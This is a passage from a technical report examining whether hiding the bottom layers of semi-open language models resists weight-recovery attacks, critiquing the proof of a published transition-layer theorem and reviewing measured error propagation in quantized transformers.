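Their abstract states that the stream's variance grows exponentially with depth, but their lemma only places the growth between linear and exponential. In the lemma's formula, each layer multiplies the variance $\sigma^2$ by about $1 + 1/\sigma$, which adds about $\sigma$ to it. So $\sigma$ rises by about one half per layer, and the variance grows with the square of the depth. With quadratic growth, each late layer would still approach the identity, but their bound on the total effect of an early change would keep rising as a power of the depth. The theorem's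 conclusion that this effect stays below a fixed limit depends on exponential growth.

The measurements are mixed too. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that variance accumulates with depth during training while the layers' own contributions grow only moderately, as the argument requires. Sun and colleagues also show Jacobians from Llama2-7B that look increasingly like the identity in late layers. But they averaged these over tokens, which can hide large responses that have opposite signs for different tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the size of $J$ relative to $I+J$ fell from 96% to 52% with depth, so late layers there are closer to the identity than early ones but still respond substantially to changes in their input.

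Sun and colleagues tested the importance of layers more directly by deleting them one at a time, without retraining, and running the models on benchmarks. In pre-norm models such as Llama2-13B, deleting an early layer did far more harm than deleting one beyond about the 18th. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, deleting a late layer did more harm. They then trained two 130-million-parameter models, one pre-norm and one post-norm but otherwise identical, and found the same difference.

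A short calculation may explain this. Suppose each layer adds a vector as long as the stream, and post-normalization then rescales the sum. An error that doesn't change the added vector shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at each layer, so almost nothing is left of it after 31 layers. In a pre-norm model whose layers all add vectors of equal length, the same error would shrink by a factor of less than 6 over all 31 layers.

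Deleting a layer is a very large error, so these tests cannot measure the gain for small errors. They also do not separate the layer's own importance from the reaction of the layers above. But the reversal shows that the special role of bottom layers depends on the architecture, so a vendor could not assume that the same layers are worth hiding in a model that normalizes differently. Some models use Peri-LN, which *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) describes as normalizing both before and after each step to limit the growth of the stream.

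### Limits on the gain

A function has a Lipschitz constant $K$ if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than $K$ times that amount. If a layer's contribution $F$ has constant $K$, the layer can multiply an absolute error by at most $1+K$.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ordinary attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In a simple example, each token is a single number and the attention score between two tokens is their product. If the tokens are 0, 100 and −100, the first token gives all three the same score, so its output is their average, 0. If the first token changes to 0.01, its scores become approximately 0, 1 and −1, the softmax gives the most weight to the token with value 100, and the output jumps to about 57.5. Spreading the other two tokens further apart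 can make the jump arbitrarily large.

Normalization prevents this extreme case by keeping the inputs to attention within a fixed range. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calls the restriction to bounded inputs insignificant in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. Castin and colleagues proved that on bounded inputs the constant grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens, until the text is so long that a different bound applies. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to the fourth root. Increasing the length from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the square-root bound by 10 but the measured sensitivity by only about 3.

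A newer bound takes account of where attention goes. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, showed that the softmax's contribution to the sensitivity of one token's attention is at most

$$p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are that token's two largest attention weights. The expression is zero when all the attention goes to one token, and only $1/N$ when it is spread evenly over $N$ tokens. It peaks at one half when two tokens share the attention equally, because a small error can then tip the balance. Yudin and colleagues tested their bound on vision models, where it was tighter than earlier ones.

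Multiplying the bounds for single layers gives a very loose overall bound. If every layer's contribution had a constant of 1, the bound on error growth across 31 layers would be a factor of $2^{31}$, more than two billion. The error could grow by any smaller factor, or shrink.

A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much an error can grow. A small constant can prove that an early error stays harmless, but the error may also stay small when the constant is large. Showing that later layers protect a hidden bottom layer would require a lower limit on this growth that holds for the kinds of error attackers make.

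### Rank collapse

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks made only of attention layers, with no residual stream or feed-forward parts. They proved that all the token vectors quickly become identical if they start close enough together or the weights are small enough. This is called rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average, which brings the vectors closer together. When the vectors are already similar, their attention weights are also similar, so their averages are almost the same. Let $r$ measure how far the vectors are from being identical. One layer reduces $r$ to at most $c\,r^3$, where $c$ depends on the weights. If $c = 1$ and $r$ starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and $10^{-8}$ after three.

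Complete transformers avoid this mainly because their skip connections form a residual stream that carries the original differences between tokens past every layer. When Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas removed the skip connections from trained BERT, Albert and XLNet models, the tokens in all three rapidly became alike. They prove only that, with skip connections, infinitely many choices of weights keep the tokens at least as distinct as they started, and their example is a network whose attention layers add nothing to the stream.

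Feed-forward layers can slow the collapse by stretching small differences. In the theorem, a larger Lipschitz constant for these layers weakens the bound. Adding these layers back to the trained models made little visible difference, but the layers had never been trained to work without skip connections.

Normalization can matter because rescaling can change how fast the differences between a matrix's rows shrink. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas also claimed that normalization plays no role, because rescaling cannot raise a matrix's rank, but a matrix can have full rank while its rows are almost identical. Yudin and colleagues point to later work in which normalization helped prevent the doubly exponential collapse.

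We can infer little about recovery errors from rank collapse, even in a network where it occurs. Rank collapse means that different tokens become alike within one run of one model, whereas a recovery error is the difference between the original and rebuilt models at the same token. Both models could collapse, one to the vector $u$ in every row and the other to $v$, and the rank-collapse theorem does not bound the distance between $u$ and $v$. Huang and colleagues nevertheless base their security theorem on rank collapse.

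The residual stream also gives errors many routes to the output. Multiplying out $(I+J_{32})\cdots(I+J_2)$ produces one term for each set of layers an error can pass through while bypassing the rest. If each layer enlarges the error by 10%, the error grows by a factor of 19 over 31 layers. Routes through five or fewer layers contribute about 18 of that 19, so an error can grow substantially without passing through long chains of layers.

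### From an error to a different token

If the final normalized vector changes by $\Delta h$, the gap between the logits of tokens $a$ and $b$ changes by

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot\Delta h,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are their rows in the output matrix. The top-ranked token stays on top as long as no other token closes its gap. In Llama2-7B the normalized vector has a length of about 64 before the learned scaling, so a 1% error has a length of 0.64. If $w_a - w_b$ has length 1, that error can change the gap by at most 0.64, and in a random direction it would typically change it by about 0.01. A lead of 1 would survive either, while a near-tie might not.

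When software always picks the top token, an error affects the output only if it changes which token ranks first. When software samples from the probabilities, smaller errors can also affect the output, but Yudin and colleagues show that the probability vector changes by at most half as much as the logits.

Long answers are less forgiving. Once the rebuilt model picks a different token, it reads that token as part of its input for the rest of the answer, so the two models are no longer continuing the same text. If they agree on each token with 99% probability, independently, the chance that they agree on all 200 tokens of an answer is

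$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%.$$

At 99.9% per token, the chance is 82%, and at 95% it is about 1 in 28,000.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the models instead agree perfectly on half of all prompts and with 98% probability per token on the other half, the average is still 99%, but about 51% of the 200-token answers match in full. The average agreement rate therefore doesn't determine how often whole answers match. An answer that doesn't match may also still be correct, for example if the rebuilt model used a synonym.

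Training on recorded answers hides this accumulation. During training, the rebuilt model predicts each token from the recorded text before it, so its earlier mistakes never enter its context. A multiple-choice benchmark also hides the accumulation if the model only has to choose one letter. An attacker could therefore see a low training loss and good multiple-choice scores even though the rebuilt model's output drifts from the original's within a paragraph.

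## The transition-layer theorem, step by step

The argument for hiding bottom layers rests partly on a theorem about infinitely deep models, which Huang and colleagues announced in their 2024 workshop paper. *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2024 preprint) contains a proof. The November 2025 final version keeps the theorem and includes comments on it in an appendix.

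The theorem is false as stated, and its proof contains several errors. A corrected argument leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. In the theorem's network, a wrongly rebuilt layer at any fixed relative depth usually has no effect on the final normalized output. Web searches turned up no published review, correction or reply, though they did not cover the conference reviewers' comments, so the checks in this section are this report's own. Most use a few small numbers, so a reader can redo them by hand.

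### The network in the theorem

As before, $X$ is a matrix with one row for each of $n$ tokens. Each layer of the theorem's network computes

$$\varphi_i(X) = (I + A_i)X, \qquad A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XQ_i(XK_i)^\top}{\sqrt{d_Q}\,\lVert X\rVert^2}\right),$$

where $d_Q$ is the number of columns in the query matrix. Row $t$ of $A_i$ holds the attention weights that token $t$ gives to all the tokens, so each row sums to one. In other words, every layer adds to each token a weighted average of all the tokens. Dividing by $\lVert X\rVert^2$ is a stand-in for the normalization step.

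The network has $L$ layers, and the attacker incorrectly rebuilds the one at relative depth $\alpha$, which is layer $\alpha L$. In a 32-layer model, $\alpha = 0.25$ means the eighth layer. The rebuilt layer has matrices $\hat K$ and $\hat Q$ instead of the true ones, and all the other layers are exact. Huang and colleagues let $L$ go to infinity while $\alpha$ stays fixed, so the number of layers below the rebuilt one also goes to infinity. The entries of the final matrix grow without limit, so the researchers divide the matrix by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get the normalized output $\hat f_\infty(X)$.

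This setting matches FT-closed but not FT-all, the attack in their main experiments, because FT-all also changes the public layers.

### What the theorem claims

Suppose that no query or key matrix stretches any vector by more than a factor $D$. Huang and colleagues claim that there is a threshold $\alpha^*$, strictly between 0 and 1, with these properties:

- Early layers: if $\alpha < \alpha^*$, the normalized output has rank one for almost every $\hat K$ and $\hat Q$, whatever the public layers' weights.
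- Late layers: if $\alpha > \alpha^*$, there are public weights for which the normalized output has a rank above one, whatever $\hat K$ and $\hat Q$ the attacker finds.

Rank one means that all the token vectors are multiples of a single vector. "Almost every" means all matrices except a set with zero volume, so an attacker who draws the matrices from an ordinary continuous distribution has zero probability of drawing one from that set.

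The transition layer is the one at depth $\alpha^*L$. Huang's group treats a rank-one output as a failed recovery, and writes in the appendix to the final version that hiding layers before the transition layer guarantees that the rebuilt model does not work. The theorem has changed less between versions than the group's description of it. In the October 2024 preprint, the group presents it as proof that small errors before the transition layer lead to failure with high probability, while later errors have limited impact. In the conclusion of the final version, the group calls the design only "theoretically inspired."

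Even if the theorem is true, it does not support the stronger wording. Neither claim is about the size of the error. The claim about late layers is only that some choice of public weights avoids a rank-one output. Those weights need not resemble a trained model's, so the claim does not show that late errors are harmless.

### The original model collapses too

Suppose each token is a single number and every layer has uniform attention, meaning each token gives all tokens the same weight. A query matrix of zeros produces this. If the tokens start at 3 and 1, the first layer adds their average, 2, to both, which gives 5 and 3. The average has doubled to 4, but the difference is still 2. After ten layers the tokens are 2,049 and 2,047, so the difference is about 0.1% of the average.

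The same thing happens with longer vectors. Tokens $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ become $(2049, 2047)$ and $(2047, 2049)$, which point in almost the same direction. After normalization, the output approaches a rank-one matrix, even though every layer is the original and nobody has attacked the model.

The general proof also never uses the assumption that $\hat K$ and $\hat Q$ differ from the true matrices, so it would apply equally to a perfect copy of the hidden layer, unless the true matrices happened to fall in the excluded set. Huang and colleagues assume elsewhere that the original model performs well. A model that gives every token the same vector cannot perform well, because it has to predict the same next word at every position.

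The rank-one result also holds only in the limit. At any finite depth, the output has the same rank as the input. All the attention weights are positive and each row sums to one, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem every eigenvalue of $A_i$ except 1 has an absolute value below 1. Therefore −1 is not an eigenvalue, so $I + A_i$ is invertible and cannot lower the rank. The two vectors above are still linearly independent after ten layers.

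### The doubling lemma

The proof splits each column of $X$, which holds one coordinate of every token, into a common part and the differences from it. The common part is the column's average, repeated for every token. If the common part grows faster than the differences, the tokens eventually look alike.

For the common part, Huang and colleagues claim that every layer exactly doubles the sum of the tokens. With $\mathbf 1$ as a column of $n$ ones, the claim is

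$$\mathbf 1^\top \varphi_i(X) = \mathbf 1^\top X + \mathbf 1^\top A_i X = 2\,\mathbf 1^\top X.$$

The final step requires $\mathbf 1^\top A_i X = \mathbf 1^\top X$. For a general $X$, this holds only if every column of $A_i$ sums to one, so that each token receives as much total attention as it gives. The softmax guarantees that the rows sum to one, but not the columns.

The lemma fails in a small example with tokens 2 and 1 and $Q = K = 1$. Here $\lVert X\rVert^2 = 5$, and the scores are the products of the tokens divided by 5.

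| | Score for token 2 | Score for token 1 | Attention to token 2 | Attention to token 1 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 3.599 |
| Token 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 2.550 |

The larger token receives 1.15 units of attention and the smaller one 0.85, so the sum of the values more than doubles, to 6.15 instead of 6.

The proof writes each column as a combination of the eigenvectors of $A_i$ and mistakenly assumes that these eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, but attention matrices are usually not symmetric. In the example, the eigenvectors are $(1, 1)$ and about $(0.73, -1)$. Their dot product is about −0.27, so they are not perpendicular.

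A weaker version of the lemma is true. When the tokens are already very similar, every weighted average of them is close to the plain average, and the sum almost doubles. The common part therefore grows at about the claimed rate in the long run. It approaches a weighted average of the input tokens, with weights that depend on the attention in the early layers, so it need not approach the plain average.

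### How fast the differences can grow

For the differences, the proof subtracts each column's average and measures the length of what is left. One layer multiplies this length by at most $1 + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest factor by which attention can stretch a column whose entries sum to zero. This bound is correct, but the rest of the proof needs $\beta$ to be below 1, which Huang and colleagues assert without a valid reason.

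Suppose three tokens all give 90% of their attention to the first token and 5% to each of the others. Query and key matrices can produce this pattern if $D$ is large enough. Attention turns the column $(2, -1, -1)$, which sums to zero, into $(1.7, 1.7, 1.7)$. Its Euclidean length rises from 2.45 to 2.94, so $\beta$ is at least 1.2. The formula for the threshold, explained below, would then give $\alpha^* = -0.14$ or less, which cannot be a depth because it is negative.

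The problem again comes from the eigenvalues. Those other than 1 have absolute values below 1, but this doesn't limit how much a non-symmetric matrix can stretch a vector in a single step.

We can fix this error by instead measuring the gap between the largest and smallest entries in a column, because a weighted average always lies between them. In the example, attention added the same number to every token, so the differences between tokens did not grow.

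The bound on the weights makes the repair precise. Let $s = D^2/\sqrt{d_Q}$. Every score lies between $-s$ and $s$, so every attention weight is at least $e^{-2s}/n$. Each token therefore spreads a share $e^{-2s}$ of its attention evenly over all the tokens. That share contributes the same number everywhere, and only the remaining share can produce differences. The gap in the averages is then at most $1 - e^{-2s}$ times the gap in the tokens. Adding the averages to the tokens gives

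$$\text{new gap} \le \left(2 - e^{-2s}\right) \times \text{old gap}.$$

The factor is always below 2, so the differences do grow more slowly than the common part, as the proof requires.

### Where the threshold comes from

The proof next compares the two parts after all $L$ layers. The differences have grown by at most $(1+\beta)^L$. For the common part, however, the proof counts the doubling only in the $(1-\alpha)L$ layers above the rebuilt one. Leaving aside a constant that depends on the number of tokens, the bound is

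$$\frac{\text{final differences}}{\text{final common part}} \;\lesssim\; \left(\frac{1+\beta}{2^{1-\alpha}}\right)^{L} \frac{\text{differences in the input}}{\text{common part just after the rebuilt layer}}.$$

Huang and colleagues treat the last fraction as though it stayed fixed while $L$ grows. The right-hand side then goes to zero when $1 + \beta < 2^{1-\alpha}$, which is the same as

$$\alpha < \alpha^* = \log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}.$$

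| $\beta$ | $\alpha^*$ | Depth in a 32-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.863 | 27.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.415 | 13.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.074 | 2.4 |

But the last fraction does not stay fixed. By the doubling lemma, the common part just after the rebuilt layer is $2^{\alpha L}$ times the common part of the input. Since $2^{(1-\alpha)L} \times 2^{\alpha L} = 2^L$, including this growth gives

$$\frac{\text{final differences}}{\text{final common part}} \;\lesssim\; \left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^{L} \frac{\text{differences in the input}}{\text{common part of the input}}.$$

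The relative depth $\alpha$ no longer appears, so if $\beta$ is below 1, the right-hand side goes to zero wherever the rebuilt layer is. The proof compares growth in the differences over the whole model with growth in the common part over only the top of it. The threshold is the depth at which this uneven comparison stops being informative, and the network itself does not change there.

In the appendix to the final version, Huang's group stresses that it is not obvious that a threshold exists, since $\alpha^*$ might have been zero, in which case no layer would be critical. But their lemmas imply the opposite extreme, where the output collapses for every $\alpha$, which also leaves no transition.

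### Four tokens that never collapse

The argument for early layers divides by the common part, so it fails when the common part is zero. Huang and colleagues argue that, for each input, this happens only for a zero-volume set of matrices $\hat K$ and $\hat Q$. The set may differ between inputs, but they add that the possible inputs are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A countable collection of zero-volume sets has zero volume in total, so excluding one zero-volume set of matrices is enough for all inputs.

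The step about countable collections is right, but it starts from a false premise. If the doubling lemma were true, the final sum would be $2^L$ times the input sum for any weights, so every choice of $\hat K$ and $\hat Q$ would be exceptional for an input whose tokens sum to zero.

A counterexample confirms this without using the lemma. It has four tokens, $x$, $-x$, $y$ and $-y$, where $x$ and $y$ point in different directions. Every layer except the rebuilt one has uniform attention. The tokens average to zero, so the layers below the rebuilt one add nothing.

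In the rebuilt layer, let $a$ be the score that token $x$ gives itself and $b$ the score it gives $y$. It gives $-x$ and $-y$ the scores $-a$ and $-b$. Working out the softmax, the new vector is

$$x' = x + \frac{\sinh a}{\cosh a + \cosh b}\,x + \frac{\sinh b}{\cosh a + \cosh b}\,y,$$

where $\sinh a = (e^a - e^{-a})/2$ and $\cosh a = (e^a + e^{-a})/2$. For token $-x$ all the scores change sign, so its new vector is exactly $-x'$. The tokens $y$ and $-y$ likewise become $y'$ and $-y'$. The four new tokens still average to zero, so the layers above the rebuilt one also add nothing.

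The rebuilt layer cannot lower the rank, because $I + A$ is invertible, so the output has rank two for every $\hat K$, $\hat Q$ and $\alpha$. For example, if $x = (1, 0)$, $y = (0, 1)$, and each token has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the perpendicular tokens, the layer makes every vector 1.46 times as long without changing its direction. This contradicts the claim about early layers.

The input is special because its tokens cancel exactly. Real tokens would not, and even a slight imbalance eventually dominates. With uniform attention, a common part that starts at one thousandth the size of the differences is as large as they are after ten layers. Excluding certain inputs instead of certain weights could therefore save the claim, but the claim would then hold at every depth, so it still wouldn't give a threshold.

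### The example for late layers

To prove the claim about late layers, Huang and colleagues need an output with a rank above one. They choose a vector $v$ whose entries sum to zero and which attention stretches as much as possible. They then take the input matrix

$$X = [\,v, v, \ldots, v\,].$$

Every column of this matrix is the same, so it already has rank one. Each layer mixes the rows of $X$ and treats all the columns alike, so the columns remain identical and the output also has rank one.

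If the doubling lemma holds, the calculation shows that the tokens do not become equal. Each column continues to sum to zero, so it stays perpendicular to any column of equal entries, and the distance between the two is always $\sqrt2$ after both are scaled to length 1. However, the tokens can still all be multiples of one vector. For example, if two tokens in two dimensions start as $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, they keep opposite signs at every depth but remain multiples of the same vector.

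The proof thus switches between using "collapse" for tokens that become equal and for tokens that become multiples of one vector. It also has the wrong sign in one case for early layers, where a column with a negative sum approaches a column of equal negative entries, not positive ones. This error is harmless because the sign does not affect the rank.

More seriously, the argument for late layers never uses the condition $\alpha > \alpha^*$. The column sums would stay zero wherever the rebuilt layer was, so the same input also contradicts the proof's intended result for early layers, that the tokens become equal for almost every rebuilt layer.

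The four-token example proves the claim about late layers, because its output has rank two whatever the attacker does. But the output also has rank two for early layers, so the example cannot distinguish late layers from early ones.

### Rank one is not failed recovery

Even if all these steps had worked, the theorem would not show whether the attack fails, because a collapse in the rebuilt model does not measure how far that model is from the original.

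If the doubling lemma held, the attacker would reproduce the output perfectly using arbitrary matrices $\hat K$ and $\hat Q$. In both models, the final sum of the tokens would be $2^L$ times the input sum. Once the differences between tokens became negligible, every token would therefore equal $2^L$ times the average input token. Normalization removes the factor $2^L$, so both models would give the same output.

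The doubling lemma is false, but a correct argument reaches the same conclusion for nearly all inputs. Divide every layer by two, which normalization undoes at the end. Each new token is then half its old value plus half a weighted average of all the tokens, so no coordinate can leave the interval between the smallest and largest values it had among the tokens one layer earlier. From the bound on the gap, each layer also shrinks that interval by a factor of at least

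$$\rho = 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-2s} < 1.$$

The original and rebuilt models agree exactly until they reach layer $\alpha L$. By then, $\alpha L - 1$ layers have narrowed the interval, and nothing that happens later can take either model outside it. If $w$ is the gap in some coordinate of the input, then for every token the two models' unnormalized outputs $f$ and $\hat f$ differ in that coordinate by

$$|f - \hat f| \le 2^L\, \rho^{\,\alpha L - 1}\, w.$$

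The common part grows like $2^L$ too, so normalization cancels that factor, and what remains goes to zero for every $\alpha > 0$. The two normalized outputs therefore approach the same matrix, except for inputs like the four tokens above, whose common part is zero in every coordinate.

When $D = 1$ and $d_Q = 128$, $\rho$ is about 0.58. If the attacker gets layer 25 of a 100-layer network wrong, the tokens pass through 24 correct layers before they reach the mistake. Apart from the factor $2^{100}$, the mistake can shift a final coordinate by at most about two millionths of the original gap between the tokens. This bound holds for any $\hat K$ and $\hat Q$, however far they are from the true ones.

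### Why early errors still matter more here

The argument above does not show that errors disappear at a fixed layer near the bottom, such as the first, because that layer's relative depth goes to zero as the model gets deeper.

For example, if the input tokens are 3 and 1, the first layer should produce 5 and 3 with uniform attention. If the rebuilt layer makes the worst possible mistake, with both tokens attending only to the larger one, it produces 6 and 4, so the average is 5 instead of 4, or 25% too high. If the same mistake happens in layer 11 instead, the tokens entering the layer are 2,049 and 2,047. The layer adds 2,049 to each instead of 2,048, so the average is only 0.02% too high.

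The authors' intuition is partly right. In a stack of attention layers like these, attending to the wrong tokens matters most while the tokens still differ. Such errors matter less in later layers because the tokens have become so alike that attending to the wrong ones changes little, not because later layers magnify early errors. The effect also declines gradually from the first layer, so there is no special depth at which hidden layers stop resisting recovery.

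A small early error also stays small relative to the correct average in this example. If the rebuilt first layer gives the two tokens weights of 55% and 45% instead of 50% each, it adds 2.1 instead of 2, and the average is 2.5% too high. Every later layer doubles both the correct average and the error, so the error is still 2.5% after ten or a hundred layers. Each later layer therefore has a gain of 1, as defined in the previous section, for the relative error in the average.

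### What the network leaves out

The theorem's layer contains only query and key matrices. In Llama2-7B these hold about 34 million of a layer's 202 million parameters, or one sixth. An attacker also has to rebuild the value and output matrices and the feed-forward part, and the theorem does not cover errors in any of them.

Leaving out the value and output matrices changes how the whole network behaves, because attention can then only add an average of the existing vectors, so the common part keeps growing. A real layer can rotate that average, shrink it or subtract it. If each layer has uniform attention and multiplies the average by −0.5 before adding it, the common part of tokens 3 and 1 halves at every layer while their difference stays the same. After ten layers the tokens are about 1.002 and −0.998, so the common part has almost disappeared. Patrawala and colleagues found that some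 real layers do subtract, partly canceling what the previous layer added.

Feed-forward layers can also move similar tokens farther apart. The argument that every coordinate stays inside a shrinking interval depends on repeated averaging, so it fails once a feed-forward layer comes between averaging steps.

The theorem also assumes that every token can attend to every other, whereas a decoder-only model masks the later tokens. With masking, the doubling lemma fails even for uniform attention. The token 3 comes first and can attend only to itself, so it becomes $3 + 3 = 6$. The token 1 attends to both and becomes $1 + 2 = 3$. The sum rises from 4 to 9 instead of doubling to 8. In an infinitely deep network of this kind, all the tokens would approach the direction of the first one. Llama2 normally begins each prompt with the same marker token, so the final normalized output would be the same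 for every prompt, with or without an attack.

The theorem also differs from real transformers in how it uses normalization, which affects only the attention scores. Each layer averages vectors at their full size and doubles the common part, so 32 layers multiply it by about four billion. A real pre-norm layer averages vectors that it has already normalized, so its contribution does not automatically grow with the residual stream. If every layer added a common vector as long as the initial common part, that part would be 33 times its initial length after 32 layers, and the tokens would become alike much more slowly. Sun and colleagues found that nearly half the layers in several popular model families contribute less than expected, whereas every layer in the theorem's network doubles the common part, however deep it is.

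Dividing by $\lVert X\rVert^2$ also flattens attention in long texts. If the norm is the Frobenius norm and all token vectors have similar lengths, doubling the number of tokens roughly halves every score. With fixed weights, attention therefore becomes almost uniform in a long enough text. Real models normalize each token separately, so their scores don't shrink as the text grows, and a token can still give nearly all its attention to one other token.

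Infinite depth also matters because the proof's bound at any finite depth depends on $\beta$. Under the growth rates in the proof, the differences relative to the common part shrink by a factor of at least $(2/(1+\beta))^L$ over $L$ layers. At $\beta = 0.5$, the relative differences after 32 layers are at most 0.01% of their starting size. At $\beta = 0.9$, the bound is 19%, which is far from a collapse. The proof does not give a value of $\beta$ for any trained model, so it cannot show whether 32 or 80 layers are enough to approach the limit.

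To support hiding the bottom layers, a theorem would need a lower bound on the distance between the original and rebuilt outputs, for realistic layers and an error of a given size. The proof contains only upper bounds on differences between tokens within one model. The proof's failure does not undermine the experiments, in which rebuilt bottom layers performed badly, but it leaves those results without a mathematical explanation.

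## How far small errors grow in measured networks

Huang and colleagues' benchmark scores cannot show whether rebuilt bottom layers failed because of a large error or a small one that grew. Other researchers have put errors of known size into networks and measured their size in higher layers. Many of these researchers study quantization, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. At 4 bits per weight, each weight is stored as one of 16 values, which is multiplied by a scale shared by a group of weights.

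### A small error in every layer

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the attention and feed-forward weights of Qwen3-32B, a model with 64 layers, to 4 bits. They ran the original and rounded models on the same text and compared the two residual streams after every layer. The cosine between an original weight matrix and its rounded version was about 0.9955. If the two matrices have the same length, they differ by $\sqrt{2(1-0.9955)}$, or about 9%, of that length.

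After 64 layers, each adding its own rounding errors, the relative error in the residual stream was about 15% by one figure and 24.5% by another, which averages over three collections of text. The layers therefore cannot have amplified ordinary rounding errors much. If each layer had multiplied the error by 1.1, even a 1% error from the first layer would have grown about 400-fold over the remaining 63, leaving the final vector unrelated to the original.

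Something the models learn in training must slow the growth of error, because small rounding errors alone don't explain the result. Chen and colleagues also rounded a version of the Qwen model with random weights. Rounding changed these weights by almost the same proportion as the trained ones, but the final relative error was 6.7 times as large. In OLMo3-7B, it was 3.7 times as large. Even in the random Qwen model, relative error grew only as depth to the power of 0.3, or by a factor of about 3.5 from the first layer to the last.

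To find the cause, they split the change in error at each layer into parts. Let $e_\ell$ be the error that enters layer $\ell$ and $\delta_\ell$ the error in what that layer adds to the stream. Then

$$\lVert e_{\ell+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert e_\ell\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta_\ell\rVert^2 + 2\,e_\ell\cdot\delta_\ell.$$

If the two errors have lengths 4 and 3 and are perpendicular, the new error has length 5. If $\delta_\ell$ points partly against $e_\ell$, with a cosine of −0.5, the new error has length 3.6, which is less than 4 even though the layer added its own error. In the trained Qwen model, the last term was negative in most layers, and over the first 48 layers it canceled 50.2% of what the $\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert^2$ terms added. In the random model it canceled almost nothing.

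The error $\delta_\ell$ comes from rounding the layer's own weights and from the layer's response to the error in its input. Chen and colleagues measured these separately and found that the response to the input error accounted for 99.9% of the cancellation. This matters for semi-open models because the exact public layers above a rebuilt one have no rounding errors but still respond to the error in their input.

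These figures permit a rough estimate of the gain. Call the response $r$. Chen and colleagues report that it was comparable in size to the error from the rounded weights. If the two were equal and perpendicular, then $\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert^2 = 2\lVert r\rVert^2$. Canceling half of that means $2\,e_\ell\cdot r \approx -\lVert r\rVert^2$, and therefore

$$\lVert e_\ell + r\rVert^2 = \lVert e_\ell\rVert^2 + 2\,e_\ell\cdot r + \lVert r\rVert^2 \approx \lVert e_\ell\rVert^2.$$

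By this estimate, an inherited error keeps roughly the same absolute size through a typical layer, and its relative size falls if the norm of the residual stream grows. The estimate is an average over 48 layers, so it could hide rapid growth in the first few.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the cancellation limits the error. In layers 17 to 48, they replaced each $\delta_\ell$ with an error of the same length perpendicular to the inherited one. This raised the final relative error by a factor of 2.94. Reversing the direction of $\delta_\ell$ wherever it had opposed the inherited error raised the final error by a factor of 8.41.

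### What a 20% error does to the answers

Rounding Qwen3-32B produced an error of around 20% at the end of the network, but its average accuracy on six benchmark tests fell by only 0.43 percentage points. The rounded model's top-ranked next token differed from the original's at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text. Rounding therefore preserved accuracy much better than fidelity to the original model, and these disagreements compound over a long answer.

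Geometry explains part of the tolerance. The error mostly rotated the final vector, by about 12.5 degrees on average, and hardly changed its length. A token's logit depends on the angle between the final vector and that token's row of the output matrix. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a rotation in a random direction barely changes the angle to any particular row. Chen and colleagues measured an average change in this angle of 0.159 degrees, 79 times smaller than the rotation. The logits of top-ranked tokens also changed proportionally less than those of lower-ranked tokens, because the top-ranked tokens' rows are closer in direction to the final vector.

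These results make it less likely that small errors explain why rebuilt bottom layers fail. Llama2-70B with two rebuilt bottom layers scored no better than guessing on PIQA. If errors grow through its later layers roughly as they do in Qwen3-32B, the replacement must have been very inaccurate, or its errors must have pointed in unusually damaging directions. Rounding errors are a poor guide to whether a replacement's errors point in such directions, because they have little structure. A trained replacement could be consistently wrong, for instance by always missing the same feature of the text.

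Even with rounding errors, the cancellation was too weak at about 0.28% of positions, and the length of the residual stream changed drastically there. Chen and colleagues excluded these positions from their averages and studied them separately. Only some of them led to wrong outputs.

### One inexact layer among exact ones

Rounding every layer mixes old errors with new ones. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) reports an experiment that rounded one layer of OPT-2.7b at a time and left the others exact, which is closer to a semi-open model with a single rebuilt layer. The researchers measured the relative error after the rounded layer and after each later one. Relatively large errors from early layers fluctuated a little but stayed at about the same level through the rest of the network, so the gain, as defined earlier, was close to 1.

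An early error can do harm even at a gain of 1, and according to the paper, an error in a single layer can significantly degrade the model. But the experiment gives no evidence of a depth at which errors suddenly stop growing.

Arai and Ichikawa (2025), in *Quantization Error Propagation*, rounded only the first 10 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers and found that the error kept growing through the 22 exact layers above. But they measured squared absolute error, which can grow even when relative error doesn't. If the norm of the residual stream tripled and relative error stayed constant, squared absolute error would grow ninefold. Their curve therefore doesn't show whether the gain in relative error was above or below 1.

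*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) includes a theorem that each later layer can multiply an early error by at most $1+K$, where $K$ limits the layer's response. The paper uses this theorem to explain why early errors matter most. But like the Lipschitz bounds discussed earlier, the theorem gives only an upper bound and doesn't show that such growth happens.

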